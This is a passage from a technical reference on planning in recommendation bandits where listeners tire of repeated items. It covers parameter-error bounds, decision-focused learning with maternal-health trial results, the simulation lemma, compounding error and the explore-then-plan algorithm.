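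To compare policies, Warlop and colleagues built a simulator from the film data with ten genres and a window of five. With the parameters known, the greedy policy earned an average rating of 3.536 and the optimal policy 3.555, so planning ahead gained only about 0.02 stars. Their learning algorithm reached 3.540 after 2,000 steps, while a bandit algorithm that learned the same reward model but chose greedily reached 3.43.

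The gains were much larger in a simulator based on 15 days of advertising data from the company Criteo. Each user had seen two versions of a display, A and B, at different frequencies. The simulator used a separate estimated click probability for each version after each of the 1,024 possible sequences of the last ten displays. Always showing B produced 46% more clicks than always showing A. The greedy policy produced 61% more and the optimal policy 95% more. The learning algorithm, which assumed a polynomial that the simulator did not follow, reached 76% more by the end.

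The 95% figure is probably too high. The optimal policy chooses sequences with high estimated click rates, and some of those estimates are high by chance. The same simulator evaluates the policy, so it counts these errors as real gains. The estimates also assume that recent displays caused the differences in clicks, although users who saw different sequences may have differed in other ways. A live test of the alternating policy would address both problems.

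Zvi and Kaminka report a live trial with 34 users of ElliQ, a home robot that suggests activities to older people. A bandit algorithm chose among activities that satisfied the company's existing limits on repetition. The acceptance rate rose from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% for the company's earlier rules. The trial had no version without the limits, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from avoiding boredom and how much from learning what people like.

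The threshold-learning algorithm was tested only in simulation. The preferences came from records of 117 users for 42 activities, but most of the boredom thresholds were drawn at random. With limits on how soon an activity could be repeated, learning the thresholds raised the average number of accepted suggestions per session from 2.49 to 4.58. This shows that the algorithm can find thresholds when they exist, but not that real users have them.

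Learning was also slow. The faster version needed an average of 562 sessions to find the thresholds in this setting, or about nine months at two sessions a day. People's tolerance for repetition could change in that time.

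## How parameter error becomes loss for a plan fixed in advance

Errors in γ and λ reduce reward only if they change what the system plays. When the system chooses its whole plan in advance, these errors distort the predicted reward of each pull. The distortions add up to an error in each plan's predicted total, which can make a worse plan look best.

### The error in a single forecast

Under a fixed plan, an arm's average satiation at step t is the sum of γ^(t−i) over its earlier pulls i. Call this sum S, and let Ŝ be the same sum with the estimate γ̂ in place of γ. The first pull gives b, so the forecast error is the difference between λ̂Ŝ and λS, which has two parts:

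λ̂Ŝ − λS = (λ̂ − λ)Ŝ + λ(Ŝ − S).

Both parts are largest when the plan pulls the arm at every step. Ŝ then approaches γ̂/(1−γ̂), and the gap between Ŝ and S approaches the error in γ divided by (1−γ̂)(1−γ). Liu and colleagues use this to show that the forecast error is at most

(error in λ) × γ̂/(1−γ̂) + λ × (error in γ)/((1−γ̂)(1−γ)).

Suppose λ is 2 and the estimate is 2.1. If γ is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.82, the two parts of the bound are 0.46 and 1.11, for a total of 1.57. If γ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.52, the bound is 0.275. The parameter errors are the same, but slower recovery makes the bound almost six times as large.

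Endless repetition attains the bound in both cases. With γ = 0.8, the true long-run loss to satiation is 8 and the forecast is 9.57. With γ = 0.5, the figures are 2 and 2.275. The errors in λ and γ add up because both estimates are too high. If the estimate of λ were 1.9 instead, the actual error for γ = 0.8 would be 0.66, while the bound would still be 1.57. Least squares usually produces errors that offset each other in this way.

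Resting the arm also reduces the error. If the plan pulls the γ = 0.8 arm every fifth step, the long-run forecast from the original estimates of 0.82 and 2.1 is off by only 0.26.

The bound grows without limit as γ̂ approaches 1, so Liu and colleagues assume that the estimate stays below some constant less than 1. Least squares does not guarantee this when the noise is normally distributed, so a service would have to cap its estimates.

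### From wrong forecasts to a wrong choice

Let V(π) be the true value of plan π and V̂(π) its forecast value. Let π* be the best fixed plan and π̂ the plan with the highest forecast. The planning loss is then

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no plan has a higher forecast than π̂. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the model underestimates the best plan's value plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen plan's value. Errors that affect both plans equally cancel. If the model overestimates every arm's base reward by half a point, the first bracket falls by T/2, the last rises by T/2, and the chosen plan stays the same.

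Liu and colleagues ignore this cancellation to obtain a general rate. Each bracket is at most T times the largest error in a single forecast, and that error shrinks as 1/√n with n visits. In Proposition 5, they state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the forecast value of a fixed plan is within a constant times T/√n of its true value. Applying this bound to both π* and π̂ limits the planning loss at the same rate.

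The system chooses π̂ with the same data that produced the estimates, so a guarantee for one plan fixed in advance would not be enough. The proof instead bounds the parameter errors first, which covers all plans at once.

Lookahead planning with windows of √T steps adds a search loss of order √T, which Liu and colleagues bound within the estimated model. If n grows in proportion to T, the estimation term T/√n is also of order √T. The total loss compared with the best fixed plan is then of order √T, and the loss per step shrinks as 1/√T.

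The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. For the arm with γ = 0.8 and λ = 2, 120 fresh visits of 11 pulls each gave typical errors of 0.008 in γ and 3% in λ. If both estimates are too high by these amounts, the error in one forecast is at most 0.67. The bound on the planning loss over 100 steps is then about 134, even if no other arm has a larger forecast error. That is more than a quarter of 491, the value of the best plan found for the 100-step test with five arms.

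### Four steps and two arms

A small example shows how far the bound can be from the actual loss. It has four steps and two arms. The first arm has b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, and the second always gives a reward of 1. The best plan pulls the first arm at steps 1 and 4 and the second arm in between. Its total reward is 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 minus a satiation penalty of 0.375, or 7.625.

Suppose the system knows everything except γ. By direct calculation, its estimate leads to one of four choices:

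| Estimate of γ | Pulls of the first arm | True reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.291 | All four steps | 5.625 | 2 |
| 0.291 to 0.457 | Steps 1, 2 and 4 (or 1, 3 and 4) | 7.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.457 to 0.874 | Steps 1 and 4 | 7.625 | 0 |
| Above 0.874 | Any one step | 6 | 1.625 |

In this example, underestimating γ is more dangerous than overestimating it. An estimate of 0.87 is too high by 0.37 and causes no loss, while an estimate of 0.45 is too low by only 0.05 and causes a loss of 0.25. Least squares on one long record tends to underestimate γ.

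For the estimate of 0.45, the bound from the previous part is about 4.4, more than 17 times the actual loss. Most of the gap arises because the bound assumes the largest possible forecast error at every step. The model overvalues the best plan by 0.10 and the chosen plan by 0.39. Adding the absolute values of these errors gives 0.50, and subtracting the first error from the second gives 0.29, close to the true loss of 0.25. For the estimate of 0.87, the bound is about 137, although no plan can earn more than 7.625.

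Both plans include a pair of pulls three steps apart, so any error in the penalty for that pair cancels in the subtraction. The chosen plan also has one pair of adjacent pulls and one pair two steps apart. With γ̂ = 0.45, the model underestimates those two penalties by 0.15 and 0.14, which add up to the 0.29.

Mo Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the general bound on the loss when the total reward or cost is a sum of uncertain coefficients multiplied by decision variables. The loss is at most the size of the coefficient error times the size of the difference between the chosen and optimal decisions. The bound also holds for whole-number decisions, so it applies to the satiation program once that program has a separate variable for each pair of pulls.

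The same tutorial shows that the loss is piecewise constant in the estimated coefficients, jumping only where the best decision changes. The survey *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that small prediction errors can therefore cause large decision errors. In the example, moving the estimate from just above 0.291 to just below it raises the loss from 0.25 to 2. A jump this large can only happen when the estimate is far from the truth, because two plans that swap rank near the truth must have nearly equal true values.

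#### How quickly the loss shrinks with more data

Once the estimate is usually on the right side of the threshold, the expected loss falls much faster than 1/√n. If the estimates of γ are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected loss is about 0.05. Four times as much data would halve the standard deviation and reduce the expected loss to about 0.01. Another fourfold increase would reduce the loss to less than 0.0001.

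This fast decline depends on how far the true γ is from the threshold. If γ were only 1/√n above 0.457, the estimate would often fall on the wrong side of the threshold however large n was, and each mistake would cause a loss of about 5.7/√n. The worst-case loss therefore does shrink at the rate 1/√n, even though the bound's constant is far too large.

A service can also use the distance to the nearest threshold to decide when to stop collecting data. Mo Liu calls this the "distance to degeneracy", the smallest change in the estimate that would change the decision. If it exceeds the margin of error, every plausible value leads to the same decision, and more data would improve the forecasts without changing the plan. In the example, the margin of error must be below 0.043 for an estimate of 0.5, but only below 0.19 for an estimate of 0.65.

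### Why small errors cost less in linear control

Planning with estimated parameters works differently when actions can vary continuously. In linear-quadratic control, the state x is a list of numbers that follows

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where u is the action and w is noise. The controller tries to keep a weighted sum of squared states and squared actions small on average. The best action is always a fixed multiple of the state, u = Kx, and a standard equation gives K from A and B.

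*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyzes a controller that computes its feedback gain K from estimates of the system matrices A and B as if they were exact. If the estimates are off by at most ε and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². With N samples, ε typically shrinks as 1/√N, so the extra cost shrinks as 1/N. The paper also proves a similar result for systems in which the controller sees only noisy measurements of the state.

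The extra cost is quadratic in the error in A or B because a small error changes K only slightly, and the cost barely changes with K near its minimum. For example, suppose the state x is a single number, with A = B = 1, noise variance 1 and cost x² + u². The lowest possible average cost is 1.618. If the controller uses 1.1 for A, the cost rises by 0.021. If it uses 1.05, the error is half as large and the cost rises by 0.0052, about a quarter as much.

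A satiation plan cannot change slightly in this way, because at each step the system either pulls an arm or does not. Small errors therefore cause no loss until they change the plan, and then the loss jumps. If the system could choose the exact time of each pull, a small error would shift the times slightly, and the loss would again be roughly quadratic in the error as long as the number of pulls stayed the same.

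The fast rate in linear control applies only to small errors. Suppose the true A in the example is 2 but the controller is computed for A = 1. Then K = −0.618, and the state grows by a factor of about 1.38 at every step, so the cost grows without limit. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier controller that Dean and colleagues designed to tolerate model error. The earlier controller's guarantee allows larger errors, but its extra cost grows in proportion to ε, so planning as if the estimates were exact is better once they are accurate enough.

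Satiation decays regardless of what the system plays, so it has no comparable instability. In the four-step example, the loss is at most 2, however wrong the estimate of γ is.

### Fitting the model to the decision

Suppose again that the estimates in the four-step example are spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the service adds 0.1 to every estimate before planning, its forecasts get worse, but its expected loss drops from about 0.05 to 0.0005. The loss drops because the adjustment moves the estimates away from the nearby threshold at 0.457, while the upper threshold remains far away.

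Predict-then-optimize first fits a model to make accurate predictions and then plans with it. According to *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, this is still the dominant approach in many applications. Decision-focused learning instead chooses the model's parameters by how good the resulting decisions are on recorded cases.

Mo Liu illustrates the difference with two routes. One has a fixed cost of 1, and the cost of the other depends on a variable such as the weather. The better choice changes when this variable passes about 1. A straight line fitted to the second route's cost by least squares predicts it well overall but puts the change at 4. A line that predicts the cost less well but puts the change at about 1 leads to nearly optimal decisions.

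A similar problem arises when a service fits one pair of parameters to different kinds of listeners. In the earlier example, half the visitors had γ = 0.4 and half had γ = 0.6, and least squares on long visits converged to γ = 0.78 and λ = 1.13. In the four-step problem, these estimates lead the service to pull the first arm at steps 1, 2 and 4. This plan earns 7.30 on average, while pulling that arm only at steps 1 and 4 would earn 7.58, and fitting to more visits would not correct the mistake.

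Raising λ to 1.45 while keeping γ at 0.78 gives the better plan but makes some forecasts worse. Under endless repetition, the true average loss is 3.25, while the least-squares estimates predict 4.0 and the adjusted ones predict 5.1. Decision-focused learning would select the adjusted values because its objective depends only on the plan. The service could instead estimate a separate average penalty for each gap, which would improve both the forecasts and the plan.

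#### When the model is already right

Decision-focused learning helps most when no parameter values make the model fit reality. Mo Liu explains that if the model is right, this method can learn more slowly than ordinary prediction, because judging parameters only by the decisions they lead to discards information. In the four-step problem, every estimate between 0.457 and 0.874 leads to the same plan, so we cannot tell from decision quality alone that 0.5 is a better estimate than 0.85.

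The difference matters when the problem changes. Suppose the service settles on an estimate of 0.85, and the second arm's reward then rises from 1 to 1.4. The best plan still pulls the first arm at steps 1 and 4, but the service now pulls it only once and loses 1.225 in reward. An estimate of 0.5 would still give the right plan. Accurate parameters therefore matter more to a service whose catalogue changes often.

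The flat steps also make training difficult. Most fitting methods adjust a model's parameters in whichever direction reduces the loss, but here a small adjustment usually leaves the decision loss unchanged. Researchers therefore often train on a smoother substitute.

### Results from maternal health

The best evidence that decision-focused learning works in practice comes from a phone service for pregnant women and new mothers in India. The nonprofit ARMMAN sends them automated health messages, but many stop listening. Health workers can call only a limited number of women each week to encourage them, so the planner must choose whom to call.

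*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) treats each woman as an arm of a restless bandit, whose arms can change state whether or not the planner pulls them. A woman is engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaged otherwise. A neural network uses details such as age, education and income to predict how likely she is to move between these states with and without a call.

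The planner then computes a Whittle index for each woman, which is the smallest payment for not calling her that would make not calling as good as calling. The health workers call the women with the highest indices. Unlike a fixed plan, this policy responds to each woman's current state, but a prediction error still matters only if it changes who gets a call.

The standard two-stage method trains the network to predict the recorded changes in engagement. The decision-focused method trains it to improve an estimate of the engagement that the resulting calls would produce, which requires knowing how a small change in the predictions affects the calls. The usual search for the index doesn't provide this information, so Wang and colleagues instead write the index as the solution of a set of linear equations. A woman is also either in the top group or not, so a small change in the predictions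 usually has no effect on who is called. They therefore replace this cutoff with a gradual one during training.

Computing time grows linearly with the number of women, whereas with earlier methods it grew exponentially. In tests on synthetic data and on ARMMAN's records, the two-stage method made the most accurate predictions. The decision-focused method predicted slightly less well but chose much better calls.

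Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report a randomized trial of the two methods with 9,000 women. One group of 3,000 received no live calls. In each of the other two groups, health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks, using a different method in each group to choose whom to call. The outcome was the drop in engagement below its starting level, summed over the weeks. This total was 1,765 in the group without calls. Calls chosen by two-stage learning prevented 181 of it (10%), and calls chosen by decision-focused learning prevented 560 (31%).

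The size of this advantage is uncertain. In an earlier pilot with 23,003 women, two-stage learning reduced the drop by 32% compared with no calls, about as much as decision-focused learning did in the later trial. The pilot ran for seven weeks with different women, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But the pilot's reduction was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044) despite its larger groups, which suggests that chance could explain much of the later difference between 10% and 31%.

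A later study with 34,453 women tested whether calls chosen by decision-focused learning also changed health behavior. Interviewers surveyed women who had received calls and similar women in the control group whom the method would have chosen, and 1,554 completed the interview. After delivery, 31% of the women who received calls were still taking calcium, compared with 24% of those who did not. For iron, the figures were 28% and 23%, a difference that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.098). The results support calling the women whom the method selects, but the study had no two-stage group, so it does not show that decision-focused learning selects women better than the two-stage method.

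#### Applying the method to satiation

To use this approach for satiation, a service would need to estimate the value of a plan from past records. Wang and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded choices that the new policy would also have made. Records that match a complete sequence of songs quickly become rare as the sequence gets longer and the number of arms grows. If past choices were random, one visit in 16 would match a given plan with two arms and four steps, and about one in 10²¹ would match a plan with five arms and 30 steps. The service would therefore have to estimate most plans' values from a model of satiation, such as one with a separate penalty for each gap, and errors in that model would affect the training.

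Training also requires solving the planning problem many times. *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by splitting a large problem into smaller ones and using penalties to make their solutions agree. The method outperforms standard decision-focused learning on problems with up to eight times as many variables as related work usually considers. The commercial solver could not find a provably optimal plan for five arms and 100 steps even once, so a service with a long horizon would probably have to train on short lookahead windows.

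## How parameter error becomes loss for a policy that reacts to rewards

A fixed plan cannot use anything the system learns along the way. Suppose one pull remains, and the arm with b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5 has just had its first two pulls in a row. A third pull would give 1.5 − 0.5x on average, where x is the satiation influence at the second pull. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, x has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so before x is known, the expected reward from the third pull is 0.75. If another arm always gives 0.8, the best fixed plan ends with that arm and gets 0.8 from the last pull. A feedback policy chooses the last pull after observing x. It pulls the first arm again if x is below 1.4 and the other arm otherwise, which raises the average reward from the last pull to 0.838.

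Calculating that 0.838 in advance requires the whole distribution of x, whereas the value of a fixed plan depends only on the average. A feedback policy picks the better of two options, so its value also depends on how widely x varies. Both the average and the spread depend on γ and λ, so wrong parameters cause errors in the predicted frequency of each state as well as in the expected reward from each pull there.

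*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates these two mistakes. The response error is the error in the predicted reward when the distribution of states is right. The state-displacement error comes from averaging the predicted rewards over the wrong distribution of states.

### The simulation lemma

The standard tool for combining the two errors is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to analyze exploration. It compares the value of one policy in the true process with its value in the model. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model's expected rewards are off by at most ε_R. Let ε_P be the largest error in the transitions, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every next state. This sum is at most 2. Then over T steps,

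|V − V̂| ≤ Tε_R + T(T − 1)ε_P/4.

The proof works through one step at a time. Let V_t be the true value from step t onwards and V̂_t the value in the model. Let r and P stand for the true expected reward and transition probabilities under the policy, and r̂ and P̂ for the model's. The difference in value splits into three parts:

V_t − V̂_t = (r − r̂) + Σ(P − P̂)V_{t+1} + ΣP̂(V_{t+1} − V̂_{t+1}).

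The first part is at most ε_R. The third is an average of the same difference one step later, so the argument repeats there.

The middle part is the error in expected future value caused by the wrong transition probabilities. After step t, T − t steps remain, so V_{t+1} lies between 0 and T − t. Subtracting the midpoint, (T − t)/2, from every value doesn't change the middle part, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The shifted values are at most (T − t)/2 in size, so the middle part is at most ε_P(T − t)/2. Summing this bound over all steps gives T(T − 1)ε_P/4.

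One factor of T therefore comes from adding the errors of T steps. The other comes from assuming that a single wrong transition can change the reward at every later step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) studies a case where the total reward for a trajectory lies between 0 and 1. A wrong transition can then change the total by at most 1, so the second factor disappears and the error from transitions grows only linearly with T.

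#### Whether the lemma can be improved

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof counts some errors more than once. If 1% of the probability goes to the wrong place at each step, the proof keeps adding 1% even after most of the probability has already gone astray. They instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_P/2 of its size at each step. This gives the bound

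T − (1 − ε_R) × (2/ε_P) × [1 − (1 − ε_P/2)^T].

A simple example attains this bound. The true process stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, while the model predicts a small chance at each step of moving to a state that gives 0 forever. With a 1% chance and T = 100, the true value is 100 and the model predicts 63.4, an error of 36.6. The older bound gives 49.5. With a 10% chance, the error is 90 and the older bound gives 495, although no policy can get a total reward above 100.

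For small errors the two bounds nearly agree, so the second factor of T can't be removed in general. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains must come from how the model learns, not from a tighter analysis of the gap. This follows if we know only how much probability a transition error moves. A better bound may still be possible if we also know how far the probability moves and how much that distance matters.

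The lemma applies to one policy at a time. Applying it to both the best policy and the chosen one, as with fixed plans, bounds the planning loss by twice the value error. The actual loss can be far smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests the lemma on a small engine-replacement problem. With 25 samples for each state and action, the average value error was 0.50 and the bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples, they were 0.036 and 1.02, so both shrank at about the same rate. The planner found the optimal policy in all 200 repetitions at every sample size, so the planning loss was zero.

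### What Proposition 6 guarantees

Liu and colleagues apply the lemma to the rebounding bandit in their Proposition 6. They assume that the system can find the best feedback policy for its estimated model. This is a strong assumption, because the state includes a continuous number for every arm, and in practice a planner would have to approximate. With n visits, the errors ε_R and ε_P are both of order 1/√n. The proof then bounds the planning loss by

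2Tε_R + 2T²ε_P × (largest base reward),

which is of order T²/√n.

For a fixed plan, the corresponding bound was of order T/√n, which falls to order √T if n grows in proportion to T. The bound in Proposition 6 falls to order √T only if n grows in proportion to T³. For T = 100, this means a million visits instead of a hundred, ignoring constants. Even for the Proposition 6 bound on loss per step to shrink as T grows, n must grow faster than T².

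The proof also needs conditions that the proposition does not list. One step divides by the standard deviation of the next x, then drops this divisor on the grounds that λ² is at least 1. All five arms in the experiments satisfy this, but the model allows any λ ≥ 0. The formula for the standard deviation also omits the noise level σ, which appears in the paper's description of the transitions. With σ included, the step requires λσ to be at least 1. The experiments use a noise variance of 0.1, which puts λσ between 0.32 and 0.95, so none of the five arms meets this requirement.

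Keeping the divisor repairs the proof without changing how the bound depends on n, but the bound then gets worse as the noise shrinks. The next table shows why, using an arm with b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, where the system estimates γ as 0.51. The last pull left x at 3, its long-run average under constant repetition, and the system pulls the arm again immediately.

| Standard deviation of noise per step | Error in the expected reward | Sum of differences in probability |
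|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 2.00 |

The guarantee is weakest for the most predictable listeners. When there is little noise, the true and predicted distributions are two narrow peaks that barely overlap, so the last column reaches its maximum even though the peaks are only 0.06 apart. The paired estimator weakens the guarantee further because its error in γ does not shrink as the noise falls.

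Two smaller gaps affect the constants. The proof assumes that no value exceeds T times the largest base reward in magnitude, although rewards can be strongly negative. It also relies on a bound on x that holds at every step with high probability. This bound grows like √log T, a factor the stated rate omits.

### Measuring how far the probability moves

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about distances between distributions. In their example, the true process randomly adds or subtracts a number c₁, and the model adds or subtracts c₂. If the outcomes never coincide, the usual distance is at its maximum however close c₁ and c₂ are. The Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other, is |c₁ − c₂|.

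To use this distance, one also needs to know how quickly values change with the state. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most K times as much. Asadi and colleagues consider a process without choices, where each transition is off by at most Δ in Wasserstein distance. Let K be the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the true and estimated transitions, and L that of the reward. With a discount factor β, the value error is at most

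βLΔ / [(1 − β)(1 − βK)],

provided that βK is below 1. The factor 1/(1 − β) plays the role of the horizon. If K is below 1, the other factor stays bounded however long the horizon, so there is only one horizon factor. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a bound of the same form for processes in which differences between states shrink over time.

Satiation is such a process. If two listeners differ only in their x for one arm and are subject to the same noise, a pull of that arm n steps later shrinks the difference to γⁿ times its original size.

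*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to learned rewards and to policies, but only if the policy is Lipschitz. A feedback policy for satiation is not, since it switches arms as soon as x crosses a threshold. The extended bound held in all 525 of the paper's tests. It was nearly exact in the tightest cases, but in the median case it overstated the error by a factor of 29 in one benchmark and 286 in the other.

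#### Restoring the single factor of T

For the rebounding bandit, working with optimal values avoids this condition. The following argument is a calculation made for this reference, not a result from Liu and colleagues or the other sources.

The best achievable value is Lipschitz in x with constant γ/(1 − γ), whatever the horizon and however abruptly the policy switches arms. Suppose two states differ only in one arm's x, by an amount g, just after a pull of that arm. From the second state, the system can copy the best policy for the first, because it knows g and γ and can work out what it would have observed from the first state and choose the same arm. The rewards then differ only when it pulls the affected arm, by at most γg the first time, γ²g the second time and so on. The two best values therefore differ by at most the sum of these terms, gγ/(1 − γ).

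The second step is to arrange the simulation lemma so that it uses only such values. For the policy that is optimal in the true process, the middle part of the lemma contains the optimal values in the true process. For the policy that is optimal in the model, swapping the roles of the model and the true process puts the model's optimal values there instead. Both sets of values are Lipschitz, with constants γ/(1 − γ) and γ̂/(1 − γ̂) respectively.

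Now let e be the largest average error in the predicted mean of the next x, and let f be the largest error in its standard deviation. The first is also the error in the expected reward. The Wasserstein distance between the two normal distributions is at most e + 0.8f. Adding the reward error and the misplaced value over T steps gives

planning loss ≤ T × [(e + 0.8γf)/(1 − γ) + (e + 0.8γ̂f)/(1 − γ̂)].

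With several arms, the largest values across the arms apply. Both e and f shrink as 1/√n as long as the estimates of γ stay safely below 1. The loss is therefore of order T/√n, so n of order T is enough for a loss of order √T, as for a fixed plan. The factor √log T disappears because the argument uses only averages of x.

For the arm in the table, with T = 100 and no errors for the other arms, this bound is about 25, compared with 24.5 for a fixed plan. Most of the new bound comes from the same error in expected rewards, and only the small terms with f reflect the misjudged spread. Proposition 6 with the noise restored gives a bound above 9,500, although this arm could earn at most about 300 in 100 steps. If the noise were a hundred times smaller, the Proposition 6 bound would exceed 100,000, while the new bound would hardly change.

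Noise can even reduce the loss that small errors cause for a feedback policy. At the last pull in the opening example, the system should choose the first arm if x is below 1.4. With an estimate of 0.51 for γ, it uses a threshold of 1.31, so it makes a mistake only if x falls between the two thresholds, where the arms are worth nearly the same. The expected loss is about 0.0022. Halving the error in γ reduces it to about 0.0006, because the chance of a mistake and the loss from each mistake are both roughly halved. The loss is thus nearly quadratic in the error, as in linear control. This does not hold for every decision. The first pull of an arm always leaves x at zero, so a small change in the estimate can still switch the choice of when to pull it a second time from right to wrong.

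The second factor of T returns if a mistake can have permanent effects. Suppose a bored listener may cancel the subscription, and the system's estimate of the cancellation probability is off by one percentage point per song. This is Lobel and Parr's example, in which one wrong transition affects every later reward. The rebounding bandit assumes that listeners always stay and recover, so a service with many cancellations should not rely on the smaller bound.

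### When errors compound

A planner usually predicts several steps ahead by applying a one-step model repeatedly, using each prediction as the next input. Errors come from the model's imperfections and, after the first step, from inaccurate inputs. Researchers call this compounding error.

For satiation, the compounding levels off. In the first section's table, the gap settled at 1.5, because 40% of a gap that size fades at each step, which equals the 0.6 of error that each new forecast adds. In a process where differences persist or grow, the gap would have no such limit.

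One remedy is to predict each future step directly. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a separate function for each number of steps ahead. Each function takes the starting state and the sequence of actions, so the model never receives its own predictions as input. Their bound on the value error has two terms. For a horizon of H steps, the multi-step model reduces the coefficient of the usually larger term from H(H − 1)/2 to H − 1 (from 28 to 7 when H = 8). The other term, which reflects the difficulty of learning from longer action sequences, keeps its coefficient of H(H − 1)/2.

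They tested the idea on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. To estimate the value of the current policy, the learned model simulated five continuations of up to eight steps from each state. Across 100 runs per problem, the multi-step model did at least as well as the one-step model and was more accurate at longer horizons. The multi-step model took less than twice as long to run.

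More recent theory limits this advantage to certain cases. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, compare the two approaches in linear systems. When the system's state is fully visible, the one-step model has the smaller prediction error in large samples. Both models' squared errors shrink in inverse proportion to the amount of data, but the multi-step model has many more parameters to estimate. When the state is only partly visible and the model ignores this, the multi-step model can greatly reduce the bias. They also find evidence of the same pattern when a controller acts on the predictions.

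Noisy ratings make satiation partly visible in this sense. In the earlier example with γ = 0.8 and equal noise in ratings and satiation, a one-step fit to a long run gave an estimate of 0.59 for γ. Suppose a settled arm's latest rating is one point below its average, and the system keeps pulling the arm. Applying the fitted model five times predicts a rating 0.07 below average. A direct five-step regression would predict 0.24 below average, which is the best prediction from that single rating. With noise-free ratings, the one-step model is correct and uses the data more efficiently than the direct regression.

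Choi and colleagues' regression on past pulls also avoids feeding in predictions, but its estimates are not enough for a feedback policy, which also requires knowing how much a surprising rating should change the next choice. That depends on how much of the surprise is rating noise.

### Should a poor model look less far ahead?

Jiang and colleagues give a reason to plan over a shorter horizon than the true objective's, by using a lower discount factor. Their bound on the planning loss has two parts. The loss from ignoring later rewards falls as the planning horizon grows. The loss from estimation error rises, partly because more policies can then appear optimal, which makes the planner more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model. Asadi, Misra and Littman compare shortening the horizon to regularization, which keeps a statistical model simple so that it doesn't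 fit noise.

In lookahead planning, where the system reacts to rewards within each window of w steps, the window length acts as the horizon. If the model's errors have size ε, the ordinary simulation lemma bounds the estimation loss at order w²ε per window, or Twε over the whole interaction. The loss from looking only w steps ahead is at most of order T/w. The two bounds balance when w is proportional to 1/√ε, so if ε shrinks as 1/√n, the window should grow only as n^(1/4). Under the Wasserstein bound, the estimation loss is at most of order Tε for every window length, which removes the theoretical reason for a short window.

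An example shows that a shorter horizon can help or hurt. The first arm again has b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, and the second always gives 1.4. The system observes each reward, there is no noise, and only its estimate of γ may be wrong. By direct calculation, the true long-run rewards per step are:

| Estimate of γ | Greedy policy | Policy that maximizes the predicted long-run average |
|---|---|---|
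| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.60 |

With γ estimated at 0.8, the far-sighted policy waits eight steps between pulls of the first arm, because the estimate implies that satiation fades slowly. The greedy policy waits only four steps and earns more. It also earns more than it would with the correct γ, since overestimating satiation makes up for ignoring future rewards. With an estimate of 0.3, the greedy policy pulls the first arm too often, both because it underestimates satiation and because it ignores future rewards. It plays that arm three times in every four steps, while the far-sighted policy alternates and loses only 0.09 per step.

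A service therefore has some reason to shorten its window if the concern is that γ was overestimated, but it should not do so if the concern is underestimation. Least squares on a single short session tends to underestimate γ, though this bias fades as the session gets longer. In a long session, noisy ratings also lower the estimate, and more data does not remove that bias. Pooling visits from different people can raise the estimate, as in the earlier example where it reached 0.78.

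## How long to explore before planning

A system learns how a listener satiates by spending pulls on learning. Each of these pulls improves the later plan but leaves one step fewer in which to use it. Liu and colleagues join the two phases in an algorithm called Explore-Estimate-Plan. It takes the horizon T, the number of arms K and a window length w, and runs as follows:

1. Explore for about T^(2/3) steps, rounded up to a whole number of windows. Pull the first arm many times in a row, then the second, and so on, so that each arm gets about T^(2/3)/K pulls.
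2. Take each arm's first reward as its base reward, and estimate γ and λ from the later rewards by least squares.
3. Find the plan with the highest forecast reward over the next w steps, given all the pulls so far, and carry it out in full.
4. Repeat step 3 until the horizon ends.

The system never revises its estimates after step 2. It also ignores the rewards it receives while following its plans, even to estimate the listener's current satiation. With T = 1,000, it learns from about 100 steps and ignores the rewards from the other 900.

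### Where T^(2/3) comes from

Let N be the total number of exploratory pulls. Each arm gets N/K of them, so the errors in γ and λ are of order √(K/N), and so is the error in any single forecast. Over the remaining steps, the planning loss is therefore at most of order T√(K/N). Exploration itself loses at most some fixed amount per step. With constants a and c, the total is at most

aN + cT√(K/N).

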